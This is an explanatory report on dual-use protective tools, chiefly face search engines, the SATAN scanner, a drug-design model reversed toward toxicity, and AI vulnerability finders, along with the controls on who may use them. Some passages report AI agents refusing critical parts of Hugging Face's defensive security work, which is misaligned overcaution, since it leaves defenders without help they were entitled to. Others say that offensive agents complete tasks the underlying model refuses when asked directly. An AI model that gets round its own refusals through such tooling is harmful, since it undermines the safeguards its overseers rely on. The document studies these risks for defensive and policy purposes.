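# Protective AI tools that can be misused, and the controls on who may use them

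## How a protective tool becomes a harmful one

A dual-use tool is one whose same function serves both protective and harmful ends. Face search software, for example, compares a photo with a large database of faces and returns other pictures of the same person. It can help a woman find the websites that carry her stolen private photos, or help a man who has photographed her on a train find a page that gives her name.

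A vulnerability scanner checks the computers on a network for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an intruder could use, and lists what it finds. The network's administrator uses the list to decide what to repair first, but an intruder who runs the same scan can use it to decide where to break in. A newer example is the red-team model. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and a red-team model is an AI model that its makers have trained to attack other systems for testing, or whose refusals they have reduced for that purpose. Anyone who obtains the attacks it finds can use them.

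A gate is any control on who may use a tool, or which of its functions they may use. A login that a company issues only to police forces is a gate, and so is a filter that stops a face search when the photo shows a child. Without gates, a provider can only release a dual-use tool to everybody or to nobody. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice the "dual-use dilemma". One of its examples is vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons.

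Misuse is hard to block because a request often looks the same whoever sends it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might somebody who wants to help a virus escape the immune system. A system that judges only the text will therefore refuse some legitimate requests (over-refusal) and answer some harmful ones (under-refusal). Users can explain in the request why they are asking, but they can also lie. Cybersecurity has the same problem, and *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects refusal by topic as too simple for it.

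Dual-use tools become harmful in three ways: someone uses them on a different target, reverses their output, or gains access without being an intended user.

### A different target

A protective tool can become harmful without being changed. A public face search such as PimEyes works as well on a stranger's photo as on the user's own. Clare Garvie, who has studied police use of face recognition at Georgetown Law, told CNN Business that people can use the technology to identify someone for any reason, good or bad (*Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*).

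A scanner can even probe machines its user didn't mean to scan. SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, was a free scanner that the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in 1995. Its exploratory mode went on from the machines its user had named to others connected with them. *Philosophical Musings*, part of the SATAN documentation, gives a protective reason for this mode, which is that a site's security depends on the machines it trusts, so a scan that stops at the site's own border gives a false picture. But the CERT Coordination Center (1995), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handled reports of break-ins, warned that an administrator could easily probe outside systems by mistake, and that their owners might take the probe for an attack.

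Only permission separates a test with red-team software from a crime, and that permission is recorded outside the software. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on security uses of AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them act as well as answer. It calls the offensive agents "dual-use by construction". Several of them complete tasks that the underlying model refuses when a user asks directly, so a model's refusals do not reliably carry over to the tools people build around it.

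### A reversed output

A tool that detects threats contains a good deal of information about them. A scanner's report on a weak network shows an intruder where to break in, and how much it helps depends on how much work remains between the finding and the break-in. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into stages and illustrates them with a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. An analysis explains that PHP handles certain errors badly and can write data where it should not. A proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be used, makes PHP crash. An exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, gives the attacker remote control of the server.

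They also measured how much the middle stage, the proof of concept, helps an attacker. Three security experts scored proofs of concept from 1 to 4, where 4 means the code needs almost no further work to do harm. Two AI models then tried to write exploits with and without the proof of concept. Having one that scored 4 raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. At score 3, DeepSeek's successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. On nine tasks at score 1, where the proof of concept shows only that the flaw is reachable, neither model produced a working exploit. The scale is rough, since any two experts gave the same score only about half the time. Even so, the results suggest that "proof of concept" is too broad a category to allow or forbid as a whole.

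The best-known case of a protective tool becoming harmful comes from chemistry. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how its methods could be misused. The company's scientists had never considered the question. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described what they did next in a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Ekins reproduces the paper's opening in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

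The company had a program, MegaSyn, that proposes new molecules. Other models score each proposal on how well it should act on a disease target and on how toxic it should be, and the scores steer the next proposals. Put schematically, the program normally looks for molecules with a high value of

activity − toxicity

and the team changed this to

activity + toxicity.

In less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The reversal took little work because the hard part, predicting toxicity, was already done. A program needs those predictions to avoid poisonous molecules, and they work equally well for finding them.

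The toxicity figures are only predictions, and the team neither made nor tested any of the molecules. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, points out that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what looked possible in theory failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replies in the same article that a fast supply of candidates could still shorten the work. Both can be right, because the experiment shows that reversing a design tool can be easy but doesn't show how much design matters to somebody who wants a weapon. The team withheld details of its method, and according to Ekins the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more.

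### A tool that leaves its intended users

A provider may choose its users well and still lose control of the tool through theft, copying or resale. Criminals use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that imitates attackers for security tests. Clearview AI limits its face search to law enforcement, but Garvie told CNN Business that in the company's early days she knew somebody outside law enforcement who had the app on his phone. The hacker Kevin Mitnick stole a copy of SATAN before its public release.

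People can also alter copies of a tool after it is released. The CERT Coordination Center expected others to extend SATAN to look for more flaws, and perhaps to add code that broke into the machines it found. It also passed on a report it had not verified that somebody had hidden a malicious program in one copy for Linux. If the report was true, an administrator who downloaded that copy to protect a network would have opened the network to an intruder.

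### The argument over SATAN

SATAN brought the old dispute over whether to release such tools into public view. It reported well-known weaknesses without breaking into anything, and it included a tutorial on how to fix each one. Even so, one industry newspaper compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes", as Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*. Farmer lost his job as head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), he recalls that the company gave him four choices: give the program only to its customers, turn it into a product with the company, drop the release, or leave.

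The SATAN documentation argued for open release on the grounds that attempts to restrict security tools had "only made things worse", because intruders get the tools anyway and the arbitrary limits shut out people with a legitimate need. *What SATAN Is* (1995), another part of the documentation, added that intruders already had far more capable tools, and that SATAN would find problems on any network of more than a few dozen systems. Defenders were the ones who lacked this information. The CERT Coordination Center accepted the central point, that running SATAN shows administrators what an attacker would see and so lets them fix it. Grimes (2005) later wrote in *Network security* that few administrators had thought about network security before SATAN.

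The case against releasing SATAN rests on how easy it was to use. All the flaws were public, but Brown noted that the knowledge was scattered and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. SATAN gathered it for everyone, including novices. Donn Parker, a security consultant at SRI International, told the Associated Press, in *Satan Software Hits Computer Net It's Supposed To Help*, that Farmer should have sold SATAN only to experts who guard computer systems, and he doubted that it would help protect anyone. The CERT Coordination Center agreed in part, saying that a widely available, easy tool raised the threat to every site that had not yet fixed the old flaws.

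The two sides agreed about the flaws but disagreed about who would gain more from convenience. An administrator gains only after repairing the machines, while an intruder gains wherever an administrator has not made the repairs. This supports Parker's view for the first weeks and for neglected networks, and Farmer's view later, if the scans lead to repairs. The developers' conduct fits this reading. Sun Managers' *Satan-where to find it*, a mailing-list summary, gives their schedule for releasing the program to selected expert sites on 24 February 1995, to selected major sites on 15 March and to the public on 5 April. They rejected permanent limits but planned to give defenders a head start of almost six weeks. They also withheld their more intrusive tools, saying they did not intend to release them to the world at large.

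Within a week of the release, members of the Bugtraq security mailing list were joking that the hordes had not come, in an exchange that Potter (1995) joined. Farmer said in 2014 that the internet had survived. These remarks do not settle the matter, because neither is a count of break-ins.

The same argument is now taking place over AI models. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saebo and colleagues report that leading AI agents refused critical parts of the work when Hugging Face asked them to help with its defence, and that the company switched to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Farmer and Venema had predicted that restriction would cause this kind of harm. But current models can also write exploits, which SATAN could not, so Parker's worry about novices is more serious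 now than it was in 1995.

### Why a warning is not a gate

SATAN's installation instructions, Venema and Farmer's *SATAN Requirements*, end with the plea "Don't put our work to shame," which left every function of the program open to every reader. A rule in the terms of use likewise changes what a person has agreed to without limiting what they can do with the tool, which requires a technical control. The face search engine PimEyes tells visitors to search only for their own faces, but the company admitted to CNN Business that it cannot verify who is searching for whom. By 2023, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (2023), it was blocking searches for minors by technical means, but nothing prevented a search for another adult.

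A setting that the user controls does not prevent misuse either. SATAN's configuration file let administrators list machines it should not scan, which helped careful users avoid accidents but did not restrict anyone else.

Warnings have some effect. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) reports two experiments on computers set up only to attract intruders, 86 in the first and 502 in the second. Some of the computers showed a warning banner once an intruder had got in. Across 1,058 intrusions in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second, the banner made intrusions shorter, but it did not make them rarer or make intruders leave at once. A notice might have more effect on an ordinary customer who has not yet decided to misuse anything than on these intruders, who had already broken in. A rule also gives the provider grounds to close an account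 if it notices the breach.

### Five kinds of control

Providers of dual-use tools rely on five kinds of control, and each deals with some routes to harm better than others.

- Request filters use a classifier, a program that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and blocked. They suit reversed outputs, where the result itself is dangerous. They do much less about a different target, because a scan of one's own server and a scan of a stranger's can begin with the same words.
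- Identity checks establish that users are who they say they are, usually with an official document and a live photo. They supply some of the context that the text of a request lacks, though a verified person can still have bad intentions.
- Access tiers unlock more functions in return for stricter checks. In Wybitul's sketch for biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, some laboratory protocols require identification, and the most sensitive answers require a biosafety certificate.
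- Monitoring looks for misuse after the provider has granted access. It depends on an audit log, a record of who used the tool, when, on what and for what stated reason.
- Measures against leaks protect the tool, its files and its accounts from theft, copying and resale.

The researchers who ran the drug-discovery experiment suggested a waiting list with a check of credentials, and access through an interface on the company's own servers. Ekins told Scientific American that such an interface could steer its output away from toxic molecules and limit the number of molecules per user. These controls depend on the provider running the software. People who download an open-weight model run it themselves, and its maker cannot control who uses those copies.

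## Face search

A face search engine links to the web pages that contain the pictures it finds. The links matter most, because those pages often give the person's name, town or employer. The engine's reach depends on how many photos its provider has collected. Clearview AI, an American company, claims to have more than 60 billion, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*.

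### From a photo to a match

The software finds the face in the uploaded photo and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into an embedding, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on photos labeled by identity, adjusting it until it produces similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. *Face Search* (Mazi, 2026) describes a commercial service whose embeddings match a face even when the background, clothing, lighting or age has changed.

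The provider has already computed an embedding for every face in its collection, so a search compares one list of numbers with billions of others. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. Identical embeddings score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and the uploaded photo's was (0.6, 0.8, 0). A stored face with (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.96, and one with (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48. If the provider has set the threshold for a match at 0.7, the user sees only the first face.

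The provider chooses the match threshold. A low threshold finds more of the person's photos but also returns more photos of strangers. A high one excludes strangers but misses pictures of the person taken in bad light or from the side.

### False matches among billions of faces

The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly counts as a match. Multiplying that rate by the number of stored faces gives the number of false matches to expect from one search. A rate of one in a million would be very good for checking a traveller against a passport. In a search of three billion faces it gives

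0.000001 × 3,000,000,000 = 3,000

false matches. PimEyes held nearly three billion faces in 2023, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces*. The company's front page, PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, now advertises more than ten billion images, which at the same rate would mean 10,000 false matches. Now suppose that the person has 20 photos among the three billion and that the search finds 18 of them. Only 18 of the 3,018 matches, or about 0.6%, would be right.

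Providers deal with false matches by setting a stricter threshold and ranking the results by similarity. Ranking works well for people with many photos online, because their true matches usually outscore strangers. It fails when someone has no photos online, because every result is then a stranger, and the closest of several billion strangers may look very much like the person in the photo.

The advertised accuracy figures are little help in judging the risk. PimEyes' front page gives 99.5% in one place and 98% in another, without explaining either. These can't be accuracy rates per comparison, since even a 0.5% error rate would produce 50 million false matches among ten billion images. Michigan Public (2023) published sample results from PimEyes that included people unrelated to the search. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition systems, reported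 in 2019 that many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others.

A wrong match can do as much harm as a right one. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that North Dakota police treated a face recognition result as probable cause without any supporting evidence. A man in Florida has sued over a similar arrest, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen such arrests in recent years. Controls on who may search would not have prevented these cases, because the police were authorised users. A rule about what a match can justify might have helped. The service that Mazi describes tells its customers to treat results as leads, not as confirmation of identity.

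### Protective and harmful searches

Cher Scarlett, a software engineer, had posed for explicit photos in 2005 under a different name and believed that no website still showed them. CPO Magazine reports that PimEyes matched her face to the photos on a pornography site. The match made it possible for her to try to have them taken down, but anyone else with a photo of her could have found the same page.

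Other protective uses require a search for somebody else's face. A person who suspects a fake dating profile has to look up the face in the profile. A rival service, FaceCheck.ID, advertises itself for this purpose in *Reverse Image Search*, which invites visitors to "find people online by photo". The New York Times has described a 2019 case in which American investigators had pictures of a man abusing a girl but did not know his name. A Clearview search found him in the background of somebody else's photo from a trade show, and he went to prison. PimEyes' owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, says his service has helped find trafficking victims and document war crimes in Ukraine, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator’s claims of enabling ICE doxing*.

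There is strong evidence that these engines can identify strangers. The New York Times searched for a dozen of its own journalists, with their consent, and PimEyes found photos of every one. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of PimEyes, Which Performs Facial Recognition on Public Photos* quotes the report as saying this worked even when the journalist in the uploaded photo wore sunglasses or a mask, or had turned away from the camera. The reporter in GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet* found himself in the background of pictures from a 2018 press conference that nobody had labelled with his name. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes how researchers took photos from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image-recognition software, and identified people in them. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and academics.

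Evidence of actual misuse is more scattered. The Cook County State's Attorney's office, which prosecutes crimes in Chicago and its suburbs, says in its *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) that people have used PimEyes for cyberstalking and doxxing (publishing somebody's identity or private details against their will), but it gives no cases. In 2023 the news site 404 Media described a TikTok account that used off-the-shelf face recognition to name ordinary people from viral videos. Several Twitter users said they had tried to identify the rioters who entered the US Capitol in 2021. PimEyes told CNN Business that it knew of these efforts and could not prevent them, although they broke its terms.

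The most disputed case concerns agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. The US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote to PimEyes about the "ICE List", on which the activist Dominick Skinner and others had published the names and photos of at least 20 officers. She cited Skinner's statement that 35% of a face is enough to reveal the rest. Gobronidze replied that PimEyes does not reconstruct hidden parts of a face or return names, and Biometric Update found no independently verified case of anyone using PimEyes to identify a federal officer. It remains unclear how much PimEyes contributed to the list.

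Gobronidze argues that PimEyes only links to pages that are already public, and that anyone with a photo could reach them by other means. Blackburn answers that PimEyes "discovers, recovers, concentrates, and links information once scattered". SATAN's critics made the same objection in 1995. The objection carries more weight against PimEyes, because people can't replace their faces the way administrators could fix the flaws that SATAN gathered.

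### Smart glasses and police phones

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a program that picked out faces and ran them through PimEyes. A language model then extracted names from the pages PimEyes found, and people-search sites supplied home addresses. The students demonstrated the system on strangers in public and did not release the code. Every component was already on sale, so the glasses mainly let the user avoid the awkwardness of pointing a phone at somebody.

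Meta has worked on face recognition for its smart glasses. In June 2026 WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the app that accompanies the glasses. Horne (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that the feature appeared to be switched off, that its core components dated from as early as January, and that Meta said it was only exploring the technology. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The app was on 50 million phones by then.

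Police already use face recognition on phones in the street. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* reported in July 2025 that ICE had brought a tool built for border control to American streets. Early in 2026, federal agents used an app called Mobile Fortify during a large immigration operation in Minnesota. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed explain in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (2026) that agents scan the faces of people they meet and search for matches in several government databases. They object that this turns immigration enforcement into surveillance of citizens as well as migrants.

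ICE also plans to give local police a similar app for checking immigration status. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, says more than a thousand agencies could get it, while Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,200 police departments in 32 states. The Raw Story article describes a database of 250 million entries. At a false-match rate of one in a million, each scan would wrongly match about 250 strangers, and an officer in the street has far less time than a detective to rule them out.

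### PimEyes' rule against searching for other people

PimEyes' terms of service prohibit searches for other people, but no technical control enforces this rule. The site's front page mentions no check that an uploaded photo shows the person uploading it.

The company's sales material conflicts with its rule that people may search only for themselves. The front page offers "investigative infrastructure" to lawyers, private investigators and security teams, whose work involves finding other people. The most expensive plan includes unlimited daily searches and 500 active alerts, each of which notifies the customer when a new picture of a face appears. Someone searching only for themselves would have little use for that many searches or alerts. Blackburn pointed out that a stalker could receive the same alerts.

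PimEyes looks for signs of abuse in how people use their accounts. Gobronidze listed automated searching, coordinated misuse and attempts to get around the self-search rule. He told Blackburn that from 1 January to 1 November 2025, PimEyes blocked 6,998 accounts, permanently blocked 6,575 users and intercepted 7,414 searches as they happened. It counted 14,424 enforcement actions in all, of which only 0.08%, about a dozen, began with an outside report.

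These figures are small compared with PimEyes's traffic. *Search engine that scans billions of faces tries blocking kids from results* (2023) reports that the site handled 118,000 searches a day in 2023. At that rate it would have run about 36 million searches in the ten months and stopped roughly one in 4,800. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the others broke the rule, and the company may not know either, since it says its system does not identify the searcher or the person in the photo. The near absence of outside reports is not reassuring, because people rarely learn that a stranger has searched for them.

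In its April 2023 privacy policy, PimEyes said that it offered no services in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, and that it had taken all possible technical measures to block data linked to the state's residents. Later that month, Cook County prosecutors opened the site on a computer and a phone in Illinois and successfully searched for four residents, three of them local public figures.

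### The block on searches for children

Since October 2023 PimEyes has run each uploaded photo through software that estimates age, and has refused the search if the face looks like a child's. It makes an exception for human rights organisations that work on children's issues. Before the block, it had banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children's faces.

Gobronidze told The New York Times that the detection worked well for children under 14 but had "accuracy issues" with teenagers. The newspaper then tried a childhood photo of the actors Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen, in which one twin faces the camera and the other appears in profile. PimEyes blocked the search for the twin facing the camera but allowed the one for her sister.

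The failure with the profile is a software fault that the company could repair. Blocking searches for teenagers is harder because 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds look alike, so any setting strict enough to stop most searches for 17-year-olds will also block many searches for adults. The block also checks only the uploaded photo, so someone can still search with a picture of a young adult, and the results may include pictures from that person's childhood.

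### Opting out

People can ask PimEyes to keep them out of its results. The company requires a selfie and a redacted identity document, which Gobronidze says ensures that only the person in the photos can ask for their removal. PimEyes does not check the identity of people who run searches, and Blackburn asked the company to explain the difference.

The procedure carries its own risk. The Cook County prosecutors found that PimEyes' instructions told people to leave their name visible on the document, while the privacy policy told them to cover everything but the photo. The prosecutors advised following the policy. A Washington Post columnist who went through the process in 2024 described handing a selfie and a driving licence to "a company I don't trust", quoted in Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'*. In August 2026 a researcher found an open database of nine million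 images belonging to a similar service, the people-finder ClarityCheck, according to Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*.

Opting out of PimEyes doesn't always work. Scarlett first tried its paid removal plan, at $90 to $300 a month, and called it "extortion" when the photos kept turning up, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ethical use of facial recognition search site*. She then used the free opt-out, and in April 2022 the company wrote that it had removed the results containing her face. When The New York Times searched for her about a month later, the explicit photos came up again.

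Such failures are likely because an opt-out relies on the same comparison as a search, so the service can suppress only faces that score close enough to the submitted photo. An old picture, or one from another angle, may fall below the threshold and stay visible. DeleteMe, a company that sells data removal, warns in *Is PimEyes Safe* that a newly uploaded photo can bring a person back into the results. It also notes that people who have opted out can no longer search for themselves, so Scarlett would have had to give up the function that alerted her.

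Some researchers have tried a defence that needs no cooperation from the provider. Deleting photos does not remove copies that a database already holds, so *FoggySight* (2020) proposes that volunteers publish slightly altered photos of themselves, which a face recognition system would mistake for the person they want to protect. These decoys would crowd the real person out of the top results. Against commercial services whose workings the volunteers did not know, the scheme needed larger alterations and about 36 times as many decoys as there were photos already in the database, which few people could organise.

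### Matching a live selfie to the searched face

A provider could enforce the self-search rule with the technology it already has. The user would take a live selfie, and the software would check that a real person was in front of the camera. It would then compare the selfie's embedding with that of the uploaded photo and run the search only if the two matched. This single comparison would produce far fewer false matches than a search of a large database. At a false-match rate of one in a million, it would let through one impostor in a million, while a search of three billion faces would produce 3,000 false matches. PimEyes already asks for a selfie when someone opts out.

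YouTube has built a narrower service on this principle. Since October 2025, creators in its partner programme have been able to search its videos for AI-made copies of their own faces once they submit an identity document and a selfie video. YouTube takes the face to search for from the selfie video, so the user does not supply it separately.

The check has drawbacks, which may explain why public face search engines have been slow to adopt it. It would shut out the private investigators PimEyes advertises to, as well as parents of missing children and people checking a dating profile. Attackers can try to fool it with a mask or a generated video. Identity verification services have the same problem, which is discussed in the section on them. The check would also not stop a man who forces his partner to sit in front of the camera. But it would stop a stranger from using a snapshot to search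 for someone, which is the most common worry about PimEyes.

### Clearview's rule of selling to the police

Clearview restricts who can use its service rather than which photos they can search. Its customers include law enforcement, government and public defenders, according to GZERO Media, but it has not always kept to these groups.

In February 2020 BuzzFeed News obtained a leaked list of Clearview's users. People at more than 2,200 organisations had opened accounts, including police forces, retailers, banks and a sports league. Many had used free trials. In April 2021 BuzzFeed News reported that more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 American public bodies had used or tried the software by early 2020. Officials at many of these bodies said they had not known their staff were using it. Clearview had offered trials directly to individual officers, who could then search for a face without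 a contract, a supervisor's approval or a policy on permitted uses.

In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under Illinois law. It agreed to stop offering free trials to individual officers without their employers' knowledge, and not to sell access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The settlement moved the decision to use the tool from individual officers to their employers, who can at least set rules and read the logs.

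Selling face search only to the police does not control whom officers search for. Some forces have checked audit logs, which the section on monitoring covers, and caught officers making searches for private reasons. The restriction also does not protect the people in the database, who never agreed to be there, and most of the legal cases are based on that objection.

### Fines and bans

European data protection law treats an embedding that can identify somebody as biometric data, which companies may process only under strict conditions. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown it had complied, and the Dutch regulator imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total almost €96 million, and Clearview is not publicly known to have paid any of them. The company has no European office whose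 assets a regulator could easily seize. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its executives, which could put the executives personally at risk.

Individuals have had small successes. A man in Germany discovered in 2020 that Clearview held two pictures of him that he had not known existed. After a year of correspondence, the data protection authority in Hamburg ordered the company to delete the string of numbers that represented his face, as *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) recounts. A process that takes a year for one person offers little to the millions of other people in the database.

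In Britain, the dispute is over whether data protection law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner, who enforces that law, fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and served it with an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal allowed the Commissioner's appeal in part, and Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains that British law covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The judges must decide whether Clearview does such monitoring itself, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign police forces puts it outside the law's scope.

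Clearview says that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, a charity that has joined the case on the Commissioner's side, argues that only states, not private contractors, can claim state immunity. No judgment was publicly known at the start of December 2026.

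Cases against Clearview in North America have had mixed results. Canadian Lawyer reports that the company left Canada during an investigation, but a court there still upheld the order against it. In July 2026, a US federal appeals court threw out a class settlement that would have given the people in Clearview's database a share in the company's future value instead of cash. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* quotes the court calling the benefits "meager", and Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports that the judges thought the settlement mainly served the lawyers' hopes of a later payday.

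Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or surveillance cameras. Koever (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), found that PimEyes was still selling subscriptions in Germany in October 2026, at €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day. Germany did not name a regulator to enforce the ban, the Federal Network Agency, until the summer of 2026. The agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, though it could open an inquiry without one, and it declined to comment on its plans.

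The agency would first have to decide whether the ban covers PimEyes. Koever thinks it very probably does. The company's front page supports this view by advertising more than 50 million index updates a day, which suggests that its database is still expanding. Gobronidze, however, told Blackburn that PimEyes performs "image-to-image similarity search", that it keeps no database of faceprints tied to identities, and that EU and UK regulators had examined its design without finding violations.

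The Hamburg data protection authority evidently disagrees with him. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority considers the company's practices illegal. It received a complaint in July 2020 and took more than five years to decide, during which PimEyes gave addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. The authority then sent an information letter and took no further action, on the grounds that the company now seemed to be in Dubai and did not answer. The complainant, with noyb's support, sued the authority on 30 April 2026 (MLex, *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes*, 2026). noyb argues that the authority could freeze money in Europe, order PimEyes' service providers to delete data, or act against its Georgian managing director.

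PimEyes also faced a complaint in the UK in 2022, and Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes* reported a class action against it by five Illinois residents. PimEyes remains online. So far the law has changed the conduct of Clearview, which has American customers and can be sued in the US, more than that of PimEyes, which can relocate.

### Searching for a picture instead of a face

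Stopping an intimate photo from spreading doesn't require face recognition. StopNCII (for "non-consensual intimate images"), a free service that Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline launched with Meta in 2021, matches the picture itself. The user selects the photo on their phone or computer, and software there computes a fingerprint, a short code that describes the picture's pattern of light and dark. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating platforms, such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, compare it with the fingerprints of pictures they host and can remove a match that breaks their rules.

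For photos, StopNCII uses PDQ, which gives each picture a fingerprint of 256 bits (ones and zeros). Two fingerprints normally count as a match if they differ in no more than 31 bits. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128, as random strings would. A resized or compressed copy of a photo usually still matches the original, but a different photo of the same person does not. Someone who photographed a stranger on a train could therefore use such a system at most to find other copies of that photo, not other pictures of the stranger.

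Fingerprint matching removes the need to check who is searching, but it does less than face search. It works only on platforms that take part, and many pornography sites do not. Heavy cropping or editing can prevent a match. Somebody could submit the fingerprint of an innocent picture to have it taken down, so platforms need to review matches. The user must also already have the photo. Scarlett did not know that hers were still online, and she could not have used a fingerprint service to find a picture she no longer had.

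## Vulnerability finders and attack simulators

To repair a flaw, a company needs the knowledge an intruder would need to exploit it, so security software has no equivalent of the picture fingerprint.

### From scan to patch

Work on a flaw usually passes through five stages. A defender and an attacker do much the same things until the last one.

| Stage | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Lists the software on the company's own network, or reads its own code | Lists the software that the target runs |
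| Find | Identifies a flaw in it | Identifies a flaw in it |
| Prove | Shows that an intruder could use the flaw | Shows that the flaw is usable |
| Rank | Decides which flaws to repair first | Decides which flaws to use first |
| Patch | Repairs the software and gets users to install the new version | Skips this stage and breaks in |

A basic scan compares the software on a network with a public list of known flaws, usually CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each published flaw a number. Finding an unpublished flaw takes much more skill, because it requires studying the program itself. Such a flaw is also more useful to an attacker, since the software's maker has had no chance to fix it.

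### Why defenders want a proof of concept

Many reported flaws turn out not to be flaws, so defenders have to check them before patching. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program that much other software relies on. He received 45 reports from a scanning project run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He had assessed 34 of them by early November 2026 and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Volunteer maintainers have little time for such checks, and a working demonstration of the flaw shortens them.

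A proof of concept also helps rank flaws by severity. Anthropic's model had rated thousands of flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. Developers can also underrate a flaw. GPT-6 Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, showed that 30 known problems in Firefox were more serious than previously reported.

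After writing a patch, developers can rerun the proof of concept, and if it still works, the patch has failed. Maintainers also need an explanation of the flaw. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an internal test in which a model earns points for severe flaws, a working proof of concept and a good written report. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised security model, scored below the general model GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

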